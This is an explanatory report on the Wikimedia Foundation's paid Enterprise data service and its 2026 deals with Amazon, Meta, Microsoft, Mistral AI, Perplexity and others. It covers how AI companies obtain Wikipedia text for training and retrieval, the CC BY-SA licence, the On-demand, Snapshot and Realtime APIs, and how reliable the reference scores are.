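# Wikipedia's paid data deals with AI companies

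## What is Wikipedia's content, and how do AI companies get it?

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers write and almost anyone can edit. The Wikimedia Foundation ("the Foundation"), a US nonprofit, hosts Wikipedia and its sister projects and raises money for them. It also runs a commercial service, Wikimedia Enterprise ("Enterprise"), which sells high-volume access to Wikipedia data. On 15 January 2026, Wikipedia's 25th birthday, the Foundation named five companies as paying customers of Enterprise: Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, the French AI developer Mistral AI and the AI search company Perplexity.

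The five companies pay for delivery of Wikipedia's articles. The text itself was free to everyone before the deals, and it still is. To explain why the companies pay, this section follows the text from the people who write it to Wikipedia's servers and then into a chatbot's answers.

### Who writes it and who runs it

The Wikimedia Foundation states on its website that it "does not write or edit", work that unpaid volunteers do instead. The Foundation's anniversary press release, *Wikipedia Launches 25 Year Campaign Celebrating Volunteers* (2026), on pressportal.co.za, puts their number at nearly 250,000. *Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026), a data summary from the Pew Research Center, gives more than 600,000 active users, but that figure includes everyone with an account who made at least one edit in the past 30 days, so the two sources are probably using different definitions.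 Nearly 40% of edits come from approved bots that fix links, update statistics and undo vandalism.

Wikipedia has more than 65 million articles in over 300 languages and gets nearly 15 billion views a month, according to its birthday announcement from Wikimedia Enterprise (2026). Pew reported similar figures of 66 million articles and 342 languages in December 2025. The English edition is the largest, with around 7 million articles and over 5 billion words, which would take one person about 38 years to read.

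The count of 65 million articles somewhat overstates how much human writing Wikipedia contains. The edition with the second-most articles is in Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines, and has few active users. It reached 6.1 million articles largely because a Swedish linguist, Sverker Johansson, built a bot that writes them. The English edition alone draws about half of all Wikipedia page views.

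### What the licence allows

Volunteers keep the copyright in what they write. When they save an edit, they license it to everyone under CC BY-SA, a standard licence from the organisation Creative Commons. The same arrangement appears on Wikimedia Commons, the sister project for images and documents, where the licence notice on ArielGlenn's *10 Years of Dumps at the WMF speaker notes* (2020) begins "I, the copyright holder of this work".

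Under CC BY-SA, anyone may copy, change and sell the text without asking or paying. In return, they must credit the source (attribution), usually with a name and a link, and say if they changed anything. If they publish an altered version, they must use the same licence. For example, a publisher could sell a book of Wikipedia articles, but would have to credit Wikipedia and could not stop a buyer from photocopying the text and giving it away. Whether these conditions bind a company that trains an AI model on the text is legally disputed.

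The Foundation has no exclusive rights to sell because it does not own the articles, and it cannot take back the permission that volunteers have already given to everyone. It does own the servers, so it can limit how fast a given program draws on them and charge for a better connection. It can also complain about missing credit, as it did in April 2025 in a text carried by The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper. The Foundation wrote that automated copying had grown enormously, "largely without sufficient attribution".

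### Four routes to the same text

**Scraping** is the automated copying of web pages by programs called crawlers or bots. A crawler requests an article as a reader's browser would and receives the whole page, including menus, so the crawler's owner then has to extract the text. Search engines have always gathered pages this way, and AI companies do too, sometimes with separate crawlers for different jobs. Peec AI's *Wikipedia in AI search* lists three for OpenAI. Scraping requires no fee or account, and one crawler works on every website, so a company copying the entire web doesn't have to do anything special for Wikipedia.

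Anyone who crawls Wikipedia needs computing time and risks being blocked. The Wikimedia Foundation publishes a robot policy with speed limits for crawlers. For example, on side services such as its bug tracker, a crawler should make one request at a time, wait at least a second between requests and pause for 15 minutes after a server error. The news article *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the Foundation was also slowing down some scrapers.

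**The free public APIs** are a cleaner way to get articles. An API lets one program request data from another in a fixed format, so a developer can request an article by title and receive its text without the menus and other page elements. Volunteers' editing tools, many outside apps and, increasingly, commercial users depend on them. The APIs have had new speed limits since March 2026. In a notice reproduced in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026), the Foundation said that about a third of API requests came from programs that did not identify themselves, and it directed high-volume users to Enterprise.

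As of March 2026, *Wikimedia APIs/Rate limits* listed a maximum of 500 requests an hour for a program identified only by its network address, and 10,000 for one that logs in. At one article per request, a logged-in program would need about 29 days to collect the 7 million English articles. An anonymous one would need about 19 months, by which time much of its copy would be badly out of date. Bots approved by the volunteer community get far higher limits, so the restrictions mostly affect outsiders.

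**Dumps** are files that hold a full copy of a wiki's content, and anyone may download them for free. They are the obvious route for researchers and anyone training a model. According to a 2024 copy of Wikipedia's *Database download* page, the current text of the English edition was a little over 19 gigabytes compressed and 86 unpacked, which fits on an ordinary laptop. The complete history of every revision runs to several terabytes. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page allows three connections at once per network address, and other institutions host further copies.

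The Foundation produces database dumps only once a month. They contain wikitext, the markup that editors type, and a company must convert its templates and codes to get clean text. For people who would rather skip that work, the Foundation also offers a free dataset on Kaggle, a website for data scientists, according to *AI Giants Share Wikipedia's Costs*, an account of the January deals.

**Enterprise**, the paid service, delivers the same articles through its own faster APIs, with updates as they happen. Its customers are mostly large technology companies and smaller search and AI firms. The amounts they pay are not public. A free tier allows 5,000 single-article requests a month and provides a fresh bulk copy twice a month, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Enhanced Free API Accounts*. Anyone who wants more has to ask the sales team for a price.

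### One question, two uses

AI companies use the text for both training and retrieval. Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers based on large amounts of text, before anyone uses the model. Retrieval means fetching documents when a user asks a question and giving them to the model to use in its answer.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot when Jimmy Carter died. The former US president died on 29 December 2024.

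During training, months before the question, the developer ran a copy of Wikipedia and a vast amount of other text through the model. At each step the model predicted the next word, and the training software adjusted the model's internal numbers so that the prediction would be slightly better next time. The article on Carter affected those numbers, but the model has no copy of the page to look up. If the developer's copy dated from November 2024, that article described a living man of 100, and the model's answer will probably be that Carter is alive. If the copy was newer, the model will probably get the date right. Either way, the user usually sees no link, because the model generated its answer without opening a page.

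Retrieval doesn't change the model's numbers. The model writes a short search query, such as "Jimmy Carter date of death". A search engine returns a list of pages, very likely including the Wikipedia article, and the chatbot's software adds text from those pages to the model's input. The model uses the date in that text to write its answer, often with a link. The answer can be correct even if the model's training ended before Carter died, as long as the page is up to date.

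Training therefore needs only a large copy at intervals, which can be three weeks old without noticeable harm, while retrieval needs fresh pages all the time. Pew counted an average of 5.7 edits to Wikipedia every second in 2024, nearly half a million a day, so a search service has to revisit pages constantly or receive the changes as a stream to keep up. *AI Giants Share Wikipedia's Costs* presents the January deals mainly as a way to get training data. That seems only half right, because it is retrieval that makes speed worth paying for. A company that only trains models can already use the free monthly dump, though cleaner files would save it some work.

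Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, collected 171,264 real conversations donated by 613 people. Overall, ChatGPT searched the web in about 6% of its replies, and Claude, Grok and DeepSeek did so in 3% to 6%. Most replies therefore came from training alone, but the share with a search rose steadily over time. That share also depends heavily on the model. When the researchers gave the same 1,000 prompts directly to each company's model, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825.

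Searching generally helped. The researchers reran the prompts for which each model had chosen to search, this time with search switched off. Three of the four models scored lower on factual accuracy (GPT-5.3-chat fell from 3.50 to 2.81 on a five-point scale), while Claude scored slightly higher.

### Why model makers want it

Machine-learning researchers have used Wikipedia as a text source for almost 25 years, according to the announcement of *Wikipedia in the Age of AI and Bots* (2026), a Stanford HAI talk by Enterprise's head of product. Wikipedia appeals to them because volunteers check the articles against sources and argue over the wording, the text covers nearly every subject in a consistent format, and the licence means developers don't have to negotiate with thousands of authors.

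Enterprise, which sells access to Wikipedia's content, calls it one of the highest-quality datasets for training language models. How AI developers use the text is better evidence of its quality. The best-known figure comes from OpenAI's 2020 paper on its GPT-3 model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. English Wikipedia supplied 3 billion of the roughly 500 billion tokens available (a token is a word or a piece of one), or about 0.6%. OpenAI gave it 3% of the training mix, five times its share by size, because it deliberately sampled the datasets it considered better more often. The model went through Wikipedia 3.4 times during training, but through less than half of the much larger collection of ordinary web pages. This is not direct evidence about the models of 2026, but it shows that OpenAI considered Wikipedia's text better training data than ordinary web pages.

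Human-edited text may since have become scarcer. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions on politics, health and the environment, then ran the pages they cited through a detector of machine-written text. The detector flagged about 16% of the pages. Detectors make mistakes, and machine-written text can be accurate, but a developer who wants to know that people have checked a page has reason to seek out sources like Wikipedia.

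The closest thing to a measure of Wikipedia's value for retrieval is how often AI answers cite it, and estimates vary widely. The newest come from *Is Wikipedia a major source for LLMs?* (2026) by Limy, a marketing-analytics company that counted 7.6 billion citations from five AI services between May 2025 and August 2026. Wikipedia's share fell from 1.46% in August 2025 to 0.22% in July 2026, and to about 0.20% in the incomplete data for August. Nearly all of the fall came from OpenAI, where Wikipedia's share of citations dropped from 5.32% at the start of the period to 0.29% at the end.

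Other counts are much higher. Similarweb's *The Most Cited Domains by LLMs* found that Wikipedia had 13.15% of ChatGPT's citations in the United States in January and February 2026, more than any other site, and 5.21% of those in Google's AI Mode. Goodie's *Most Cited Domains in LLMs* also ranked Wikipedia first, but with 3.4% of 58.6 million citations from October 2025 to March 2026.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the questions asked. More than half of Limy's citations came from commercial prompts, which people ask before buying something, and an encyclopedia is little help in choosing a hotel. In July 2026 Wikipedia's share of citations for these prompts was 0.14%, against roughly 0.35% for informational and general prompts. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used 11,000 factual queries that people had typed into Google. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini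 with web search cited Wikipedia for 49% of them, and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, for 28%. These percentages count queries rather than citations, which would make them higher anyway. The queries also came from a collection that Google's researchers had built around questions with a Wikipedia page near the top of the results, which favours Wikipedia. Even so, Huang and colleagues found that the summaries drew more heavily on Wikipedia than on the other sources they cited.

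The steep fall in Limy's data is harder to dismiss, because Limy tracked the same customers' accounts throughout. But a chatbot can use a page without citing it. Amani and colleagues checked individual claims in the answers of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and found that between 14% and 53% of them, depending on the system and the setting, were supported only by pages that the search returned but the answer didn't cite. Citation counts therefore can't show whether OpenAI's models are reading Wikipedia less than they did in 2025, or reading it about as much and linking to it less.

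## What was announced in January 2026?

The Foundation launched Enterprise in October 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, to sell a better data feed to companies that were already reusing Wikipedia in bulk. The announcement of 15 January 2026 made some of its largest customers public. At least two of the five deals it revealed, those with Amazon and Meta, were probably more than a year old by then.

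### The first customers

On 21 June 2022, Wikimedia Enterprise (2022) announced that Google had become its first customer. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library that keeps copies of old web pages, got the full service for free. *Wikimedia Enterprise signs first deals* (2022), a Wikimedia Foundation press release reprinted by The Signpost, counted both as customers, but only Google was paying.

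Enterprise's post from that day names search engines, voice assistants, machine-learning systems and knowledge graphs as the kinds of product it had in mind. Knowledge graphs are databases of linked facts, like the one behind the fact boxes beside Google's search results. The list did not yet include chatbots that write whole answers, but their developers turned out to want much the same thing as voice assistant developers: a current copy of every article in a form that software can read.

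Selling Enterprise to big companies was harder, because its main competitor was the Wikimedia Foundation's own free service. Enterprise president Lane Becker told Reuters that it took "a little while" to work out which features would move them from the free platform to the commercial one (Deborah Sophia, 2026, *Wikipedia Monetizes Content with AI Training Deals*).

The next known customers are much smaller than Google. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the Foundation announced agreements in 2025 with companies such as Ecosia, a German search engine. Two others, Pleias and ProRata, had also been mentioned publicly before January 2026, according to an extract from TechCrunch's *Wikimedia Foundation announces new AI partnerships*. Pleias is a French company that trains models on openly licensed text. ProRata is an American company whose software is meant to credit and pay publishers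 when an AI answer draws on their work.

In November 2025 the Foundation publicly asked AI companies to use Enterprise instead of scraping the site, arguing that this would help fund Wikipedia and reduce the load on its servers, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon, Meta and Microsoft Join Wikimedia’s Commercial Platform for AI Training*. The announcement naming those three companies came two months later, but the Foundation's own documents make it doubtful that the appeal led to their deals.

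### What the Foundation announced on 15 January

The Wikimedia Foundation's (2026) press release for Wikipedia's birthday gave far less space to the deals than to a video series about eight volunteer editors, a digital time capsule, a quiz about Wikipedia's future and a mascot called Baby Globe. The companies appear in one item of a list of ways Wikipedia has evolved, alongside dark mode and new data centres. News agencies focused on the deals instead. Sophia's story led with the companies and called the deals "a major step up" in the Foundation's ability to earn money from the technology industry's reliance on Wikipedia.

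According to the press release, Ecosia, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Perplexity, Pleias and ProRata became partners "over the past year", joining "existing partners such as Amazon, Google, and Meta". Sophia also wrote that the Foundation had enlisted Meta and Amazon earlier.

Wikimedia Enterprise published its own post the same day and grouped the companies differently. It announced Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity "for the first time" and said they were joining Google, Ecosia, Nomic, Pleias, ProRata and Reef Media. Someone who read only this post would probably think Amazon had just signed up.

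The two lists are compatible if the press release grouped companies by when they signed and Enterprise grouped them by when it named them. In that case, Amazon and Meta were existing customers that Enterprise had only just named. GMX's *Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and more join paid Wikimedia scheme*, which draws on a report in The Verge, also presents the announcement this way, but TechCrunch wrote that all five partnerships had formed over the past year. The press release is the better evidence because it explicitly separates the two groups and comes from the organisation that signed the contracts.

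The table shows what is public about the eleven companies on the January roster. "The past year" means roughly January 2025 to January 2026.

| Customer | When it signed | When its name became public |
|---|---|---|
| Google | By June 2022 | 21 June 2022 |
| Amazon | Probably before January 2025 | 15 January 2026 |
| Meta | Probably before January 2025 | 15 January 2026 |
| Microsoft | In the past year | 15 January 2026 |
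| Mistral AI | In the past year | 15 January 2026 |
| Perplexity | In the past year | Mid-January 2026 |
| Ecosia | In the past year | 2025 |
| Pleias | In the past year | Before 15 January 2026 |
| ProRata | In the past year | Before 15 January 2026 |
| Nomic | Unknown | By 15 January 2026 |
| Reef Media | Unknown | By 15 January 2026 |

Perplexity's date is vaguer because the company seems to have identified itself as an Enterprise customer before the Foundation did. PYMNTS quotes a Perplexity blog post saying so from Wednesday, the day before the Foundation's announcement.

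The November appeal can't have prompted the deals with Amazon and Meta, which predated it. It might have hurried Microsoft, Mistral AI or Perplexity, but the Foundation didn't say in which month they signed, and all three could have done so well before November.

### Access, not a licence

Many headlines described the January deals as sales of content. One copy of the Associated Press story was titled *Wikipedia unveils new AI licensing deals as it marks 25th birthday* (2026), and the Reuters story also appeared as *Wikipedia owner signs on Microsoft, Meta in AI content training deals*. The text of the Associated Press story in the newspaper Newsday uses the term "business deals", which is more accurate because the companies weren't buying a licence to the articles.

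A licence is permission to do something that copyright would otherwise let the owner forbid. A newspaper usually owns its articles, so it can sell an AI company permission to copy them, and it can sue a company that copies them without permission. The New York Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft for such copying, as TechInformed noted in its report on the January deals. A company that stops paying for a newspaper's licence normally loses the permission.

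Every company already has permission to use Wikipedia's content. If Microsoft let its contract lapse, it would lose a fast feed and someone to call when the feed breaks, but it could still use the free data dumps. Law firms similarly pay database companies for court judgments that anyone may copy.

Companies that pay must still give credit, because the Foundation can't waive that duty on the volunteers' behalf. Amazon also couldn't pay the Foundation to keep the articles from Google, because Google has the same permission to use them.

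*Mining the commons*, an essay on the website of the journal Internet Policy Review, is more critical of the deals. It accepts that they can look like overdue cost recovery, but argues that they come "uncomfortably close to enclosure", the process by which landowners in early modern Europe fenced off fields that villagers had shared.

The comparison seems wrong for the articles, because nobody has lost the use of Wikipedia's text the way the villagers lost the use of the land. It fits the servers better, because they have limited capacity. The new speed limits on the free APIs restrict one free way to get the text, though the dumps remain available.

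The Foundation therefore has less bargaining power than a newspaper. It has no grounds to sue a company for copying that follows the licence, however extensive, so it has to make the paid service attractive or persuade companies that they ought to pay.

### Why the companies should pay, according to the parties

In January the Foundation's representatives relied heavily on persuasion, and they used two different arguments.

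Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's founder and a member of the Foundation's board, told the Associated Press that he was very happy for AI models to train on Wikipedia because people had curated it, and that he wouldn't want to use an AI trained only on X, Elon Musk's social network. But he objected to the load on the site. In an interview reported by Roselyne Min in *Wikipedia signs deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft* for Euronews, he said AI companies had been "absolutely hammering our servers", and the Foundation wanted to give them a feed instead. He said they should "chip in" and pay their fair share of the cost. Most of Wikipedia's money comes from some 8 million donors, who Wales said were "not donating in order to subsidize these huge AI companies".

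Maryana Iskander, then in her last week as the Foundation's chief executive, told the Associated Press that Wikipedia is free to use but "our infrastructure is not free".

Becker talked more about dependence, telling Sophia that Wikipedia was a critical component of what technology companies do and that they had to work out how to support it financially. A copy of The Verge's report on TechYes quotes him as saying that a "new sustainable equilibrium" with the AI companies was critical to both the Foundation's survival and theirs.

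Wales's and Becker's arguments lead to different prices. Wales's argument is that companies should cover their share of the costs they cause, which means charging them by traffic. A developer that downloads one dump a month would then owe almost nothing. But that same developer might owe as much as anyone under Becker's argument, which would base the charge on how much a company gains from Wikipedia because its products depend on it. Wales's argument is easier to defend to a company that knows the text is free, but it limits how much the Foundation can ask for. Becker's sets no obvious limit, though it also offers no obvious way to settle on a figure.

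Microsoft's statement in the press release fits neither argument closely. Tim Frank, a corporate vice president, wrote that access to trustworthy information was central to how Microsoft thinks about AI's future, and that the partnership was helping create "a sustainable content ecosystem for the AI internet". He mentioned neither server costs nor a price. He said the deal would help people "and the agents working on their behalf" draw on knowledge they trust. That sounds more like retrieval than training, since an agent (a program that carries out tasks for its user) looks things up as it works.

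ProRata's founder, Bill Gross, also supplied a statement praising Wikipedia for advancing credit for the use of content. The release includes no statements from Amazon, Meta, Mistral AI or Perplexity. In its own blog post, Perplexity said it was a customer because it was proud to support the Foundation's mission, and it offered Wikipedia's editors 2,500 seats on its paid business product. The value of this gift is hard to estimate because the seats cost Perplexity little if few editors use them.

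### What the parties kept private

The Foundation said the companies were paying for content "at a volume and speed designed specifically for their needs". The Associated Press reported that the Foundation gave no financial or other details, so the price and the amount of data each company receives are both secret.

In a later post, Wikimedia Enterprise described its agreement with Mistral AI as a three-year partnership. Since Mistral AI signed between January 2025 and January 2026, the agreement should end in 2028 or early 2029. The lengths of the other contracts aren't public.

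It is also unclear which uses the contracts cover. Sophia described Enterprise as a way for companies to pay for "training access", and other coverage did the same. The few details Enterprise has given suggest use in live products at least as much as training. Its post on Mistral AI mentions the company's assistant, Le Chat, and its January post describes companies integrating Wikipedia's knowledge "into their platforms at scale". A customer may well use one feed for both purposes. It wouldn't need a contract's permission for either, though the contract could still limit what it does with the feed itself, such as reselling it.

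It is also unclear whether paying customers have agreed to stop scraping. TechInformed describes an Enterprise partner as a company that uses contract-based access "instead of ad hoc scraping". The Foundation plainly wants this, but neither it nor the companies said in January that the contracts require it. A large company may run many crawlers for different products, and the team that signed with Enterprise may not control all of them.

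### Customers named since January

In its 31 March bulletin, the Wikimedia Foundation (2026) reported two more Enterprise partnerships, with Firecrawl and Aligned AI.

Aligned AI is developing AI products for families. According to Wikimedia Enterprise, it downloads whole datasets and stores them on its devices so that people can search for Wikipedia articles offline.

Firecrawl sells a tool that fetches web pages and turns them into clean data, which its users feed to chatbots and AI agents. Wikimedia Enterprise wrote that before the deal, Firecrawl handled 2 to 3 million requests a month for Wikipedia data. To answer them, it ran web browsers without a screen, scraped the same pages repeatedly and extracted the text from the code. Firecrawl plans to build the paid APIs into its service.

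Volume probably wasn't Firecrawl's main reason to sign, since three million requests a month average about 4,000 an hour and the free APIs allow a logged-in program 10,000. Demand at peak times could exceed that limit, but Firecrawl was probably paying mostly for cleaner data and a dependable supply. In *Partnering with Wikipedia for a More Sustainable Web*, Firecrawl called this its first data partnership of the kind and gave its aims as efficient access, fair compensation and less unnecessary load on the sites it depends on.

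The Firecrawl deal also makes the customer list harder to interpret. An AI developer that gets Wikipedia articles through Firecrawl could now be using Enterprise's data, and indirectly helping to pay for it, without signing a contract with the Foundation.

### OpenAI, Anthropic, Apple and xAI

Enterprise is not known to have named OpenAI, Anthropic, Apple or Musk's xAI as a customer by December 2026. None of the four is on the January list, and neither partnership announced in March involved any of them.

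One article, by Min, lists Anthropic with Perplexity and Mistral AI among the "smaller AI players" that already had agreements with Wikipedia, but this is probably a mistake. The article draws on Associated Press material, and the Associated Press story gives Ecosia as its example of a smaller player and doesn't mention Anthropic. The press release and Enterprise's post, both written to publicize customers, don't mention Anthropic either.

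In October 2026 the Foundation said that heavy traffic from OpenAI's agents may have contributed to a partial outage of a Wikidata service in May, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026). This is weak evidence about whether OpenAI pays for Enterprise, because a paying customer's software can still overload a free service.

A deal with xAI would be more surprising. Musk has accused Wikipedia of propaganda and urged people to stop donating to it, and in 2025 he launched an AI-written rival, Grokipedia. Wales told the Associated Press that a lot of Grokipedia is "just regurgitated Wikipedia". xAI doesn't need a contract to copy Wikipedia's text, as long as Grokipedia follows the licence.

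Any of the four could still be a customer. Amazon and Meta were paying for Enterprise, probably for at least a year, before the public knew, so the Foundation evidently doesn't insist on publicity. But it had good reason to name its biggest customers on Wikipedia's 25th birthday, when it was trying to convince the rest of the industry that responsible companies pay. If OpenAI or Anthropic had been a customer then, it would probably have been listed unless it asked not to be. Their absence is therefore some evidence that they hadn't signed by January, though they could have signed since.

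## What does a paying company receive?

Enterprise delivers Wikipedia's articles through three APIs. On-demand returns one article at a time, Snapshot returns a whole wiki in one file, and Realtime sends a continuous feed of changes. Anyone with a free account can use On-demand and Snapshot within limits, but only paying customers get Realtime. All three use the same basic record format, so a company can combine them without writing separate software for each.

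### On-demand

A program sends an article's name, such as "Jimmy_Carter", and usually a filter for the language edition. Without the filter, it gets all articles of that name from every wiki that Enterprise covers. The reply is in JSON, a text format that programs can read. It contains the article's text as both wikitext and HTML, the code that browsers display as web pages, along with a short summary, the licence, the time of the last edit and the editor's name.

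On-demand returns the current version of an article, so it suits retrieval. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Best Practices* recommends it for looking up an article in response to a user's action, and advises customers to cache articles they need repeatedly.

On-demand can retrieve an article only by its exact title, including the capitals. If someone asks a chatbot which president grew peanuts, the chatbot's software has to work out that it needs the article titled "Jimmy Carter" before it can request it. A company that wants to answer such questions from Wikipedia therefore needs a search index, and building its own requires a copy of every article.

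### Snapshot

The Snapshot API supplies that copy. A program requests a wiki, such as English Wikipedia or French Wiktionary, and gets one compressed file with one article per line. Customers can also download the file in smaller pieces. An example in Wikimedia Enterprise's *Snapshot API* lists the English Wikipedia file at about 142 gigabytes in August 2025. The free dump is about 19 gigabytes, probably because it holds only the wikitext.

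Free accounts get a new snapshot file on the first of each month, and paying customers can get one every day. Wikimedia Enterprise starts building the daily files at midnight UTC and recommends collecting them between 4 and 8 a.m., so the newest file is a few hours old. In January it described snapshots as "updated every hour", but the current documentation lists nothing more frequent than daily snapshots. The files can include a few articles that volunteers have already deleted.

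Snapshots suit training and search indexes, which need everything at once and can tolerate some delay.

### Realtime

A Realtime customer keeps a connection open, and Enterprise sends a record whenever someone creates, edits, renames or deletes an article. For an edit, the record normally includes the article's full new text. Customers who don't want a permanent connection can instead download hourly files of changes, which Enterprise generally keeps for up to 72 hours.

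In a sample from Wikimedia Enterprise's *Realtime API*, Enterprise published a change to the article on a season of the American series *MasterChef* about four and a half seconds after an editor made it. But in a sample from Wikimedia Enterprise's *Data Model and Data Dictionary*, the record was published 26 minutes after it was created. Both samples are illustrations, so they don't show the typical delay or how often long delays happen.

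The feed also includes a notice when volunteers hide part of a page's history. Suppose someone adds a private person's home address to an article, and a volunteer removes it and hides the old version from the public. A company that collected only new versions would get the corrected article but might keep the address in its archive. The notice, which Enterprise sends only through Realtime, identifies the version to remove.

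Realtime is the best fit for retrieval about current events, but it delivers vandalism as quickly as the edits that repair it. Enterprise's records include an estimate of how likely editors are to undo the latest change, so a company can hold back edits with a high score. Getting repairs quickly also limits the damage, because a company that relies on a monthly snapshot could be stuck with a vandalised page for a month.

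### Structured Contents

Structured Contents, an optional format for On-demand and Snapshot, splits an article into labelled fields, which makes its facts easier for a program to find than in HTML or wikitext. The record below describes an invented lighthouse and has fewer fields and layers than a real record.

```json
{
  "name": "Tarn Head Lighthouse",
  "description": "Lighthouse built in 1871",
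  "infobox": { "Built": "1871", "Height": "31 m" },
  "sections": [
    {
      "name": "History",
      "value": "The last keeper left in 1988.",
      "citations": ["cite_note-2"]
    }
  ],
  "references": [
    {
      "identifier": "cite_note-2",
      "type": "news",
      "title": "Last keeper leaves Tarn Head",
      "date": "1988-10-03"
    }
  ],
  "tables": [
    {
      "headers": ["Year", "Keeper", "Post"],
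      "rows": [
        ["1871", "Ada Flint", "Principal"],
        ["1871", "Tom Reay", "Assistant"]
      ],
      "confidence_score": 0.7
    }
  ],
  "scores": {
    "reference_need_score": 0.32,
    "reference_risk_score": 0.0
  }
}
```

The table shows why scraping can go wrong. On the web page, a single cell containing "1871" might stretch across both rows, so a reader sees that both keepers started that year. But in the HTML, the first row has three cells and the second only two. A simple scraper that fills the columns from the left would record "Tom Reay" as a year and "Assistant" as a keeper.

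Tables are no easier to extract from wikitext. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Unlock Wikipedia Tables as Structured JSON* uses the example of an Olympic medal table, which editors store as hundreds of separate values with names such as "gold_USA". To turn them into rows and columns, a program needs rules specific to that template. Editors can also change a table's layout at any time, which may break a working scraper.

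Citations cause a different problem because the text contains only a small number after the sentence, while the source is in a list at the bottom of the page. A scraper that extracts the main text may keep the number and lose the source. In some articles, the number leads to a short note with only an author, year and page, and the full book is listed separately. In Structured Contents, the label "cite_note-2" connects the sentence about the last keeper to the newspaper article that supports it, so a chatbot could show a user the original source as well as the Wikipedia page.

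Enterprise's own software can't read every table either. It gives each table a confidence score based on how regular its layout is, and leaves out the contents of any that score below 0.5. In the languages tested most, a little over 70% of tables are kept. The score measures only how likely it is that the software read the table correctly, so a neatly laid out table of wrong figures could still score 0.9.

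Structured Contents, the format that saves AI developers the most work, is in beta. Wikimedia Enterprise doesn't recommend it for live services or cover it with a service-level agreement. Both paying customers and free accounts can use it. Its bulk files exist for only some languages, and the *API Changelog* records the addition of Japanese and Arabic in October 2026.

### How reliable are the reliability scores?

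The last two fields in the lighthouse record are meant to help a company judge an article's sourcing. A higher `reference_need_score` means the article has a stronger need for sources, and a higher `reference_risk_score` means its existing sources are less reliable. A page with no citations could have a high need score but little or no risk score, because it has no sources to assess.

Baigutanova, Trokhymovych and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia*, describe the model behind the need score. It examines every sentence that has no citation and predicts whether the sentence needs one. The article's score is then:

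**need score = uncited sentences that need a citation ÷ (cited sentences + uncited sentences that need a citation)**

For example, an article with 15 cited sentences and 7 uncited ones that need a source would score 7 ÷ 22, or about 0.32. Uncited sentences that don't need a source don't affect the score.

Baigutanova and colleagues took 100,000 sentences in five languages from featured articles, which Wikipedia's editors have picked as their best. Half the sentences had citations, and the researchers trained the model to tell the two halves apart. The model's input is the sentence, the sentences on either side, the section heading and the language. This method assumes that every sentence in a featured article that needs a citation has one.

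They then tested the model on 30,000 sentences from other featured articles in ten languages. The version they put into use classified 67.6% correctly. Guessing would have scored about 50%, because the test set was split about evenly between sentences with and without citations. The model flagged 74.3% of the sentences that had citations, but about a third of the sentences it flagged had none.

These results imply that the model wrongly flags about 39% of sentences that need no citation. In an article with 50 cited sentences and 50 uncited ones that need no citation, the model would flag about 20 of the uncited sentences and give the article a score of about 0.28, when the correct score is zero. A company therefore shouldn't read the score as the share of missing citations. The score might still help rank articles, because a page with many missing citations should usually score higher than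 a page with none.

Some of the errors probably come from the test rather than the model. An editor may use one citation to support several sentences, and the test then counts all but one of them as not needing a source. German articles often list their sources at the end, so the typical German featured article has citations on only 23% of its sentences, compared with 40% to 57% in most of the other languages.

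The model is also small, because the Foundation runs it without graphics chips and wanted answers within half a second. The largest version the researchers trained reached only 70.7%, so size doesn't seem to be the main problem. General-purpose models did worse. A version of Meta's Llama 3 got 56.6%, but it had no training for this task and dates from 2024, so a current model might do much better.

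Less evidence supports the risk score. *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues, 2023) defined reference risk as the share of an article's references that come from sites Wikipedia's editors have deprecated or blacklisted. Editors had rated 356 sites by September 2021, and only 54 were deprecated or blacklisted. By this measure, the risk on English Wikipedia stayed below 1% from 2010 to 2020.

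The current model also uses monthly data on how well references to each website survive later edits, according to a technical request on Wikimedia Phabricator. The reasoning is that editors tend to remove bad sources, so a site whose links they keep removing is probably unreliable.

It isn't clear how much this survival data affects the final score. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate technical feasibility of surfacing Reference Score suggestions within Suggestion Mode*, a developer ran the model on the English article about castles. The article's 16 references included a YouTube video. Wikipedia's editors rate YouTube "generally unreliable", and links to it had the lowest survival rate of any in the article, yet the risk score was exactly 0.0.

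That result fits the 2023 definition, under which only deprecated and blacklisted sites count. It is harder to reconcile with Wikimedia Enterprise's *Parsing Wikipedia References with Quality Scoring Models*, which describes a combined score for all the references on a page and gives 0.74 as a sample value. Until the Foundation explains the difference, a company should probably take a zero to mean that a page cites no deprecated or blacklisted sites, not that its sources are good.

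Enterprise's description doesn't include an accuracy figure for the risk model. *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence, from a related model that predicts the reliability of websites. That model reached an F1 score of about 0.80 in English and 0.65 in languages with a moderate amount of data. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect model scores 1.) How long a source stays in articles was one of the best predictors, which supports using survival data.

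Neither model checks whether a claim is true or whether the cited source supports it. Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are Credibility Signals* presents this kind of data as context for a customer's own decisions, not as a verdict on accuracy.

### Keeping a copy of English Wikipedia current

A company that wants its chatbot to search an up-to-date copy of English Wikipedia could send a crawler to fetch all 7 million articles. At 100 requests a second, for example, this would take about 19 hours.

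Volunteers keep editing during the crawl. Baigutanova and colleagues put the rate at about six edits a second across all languages. If, for example, a third of those were to English articles, there would be about 140,000 English edits during the crawl. About half would be to pages the crawler had already copied, so the finished copy would miss about 70,000 edits.

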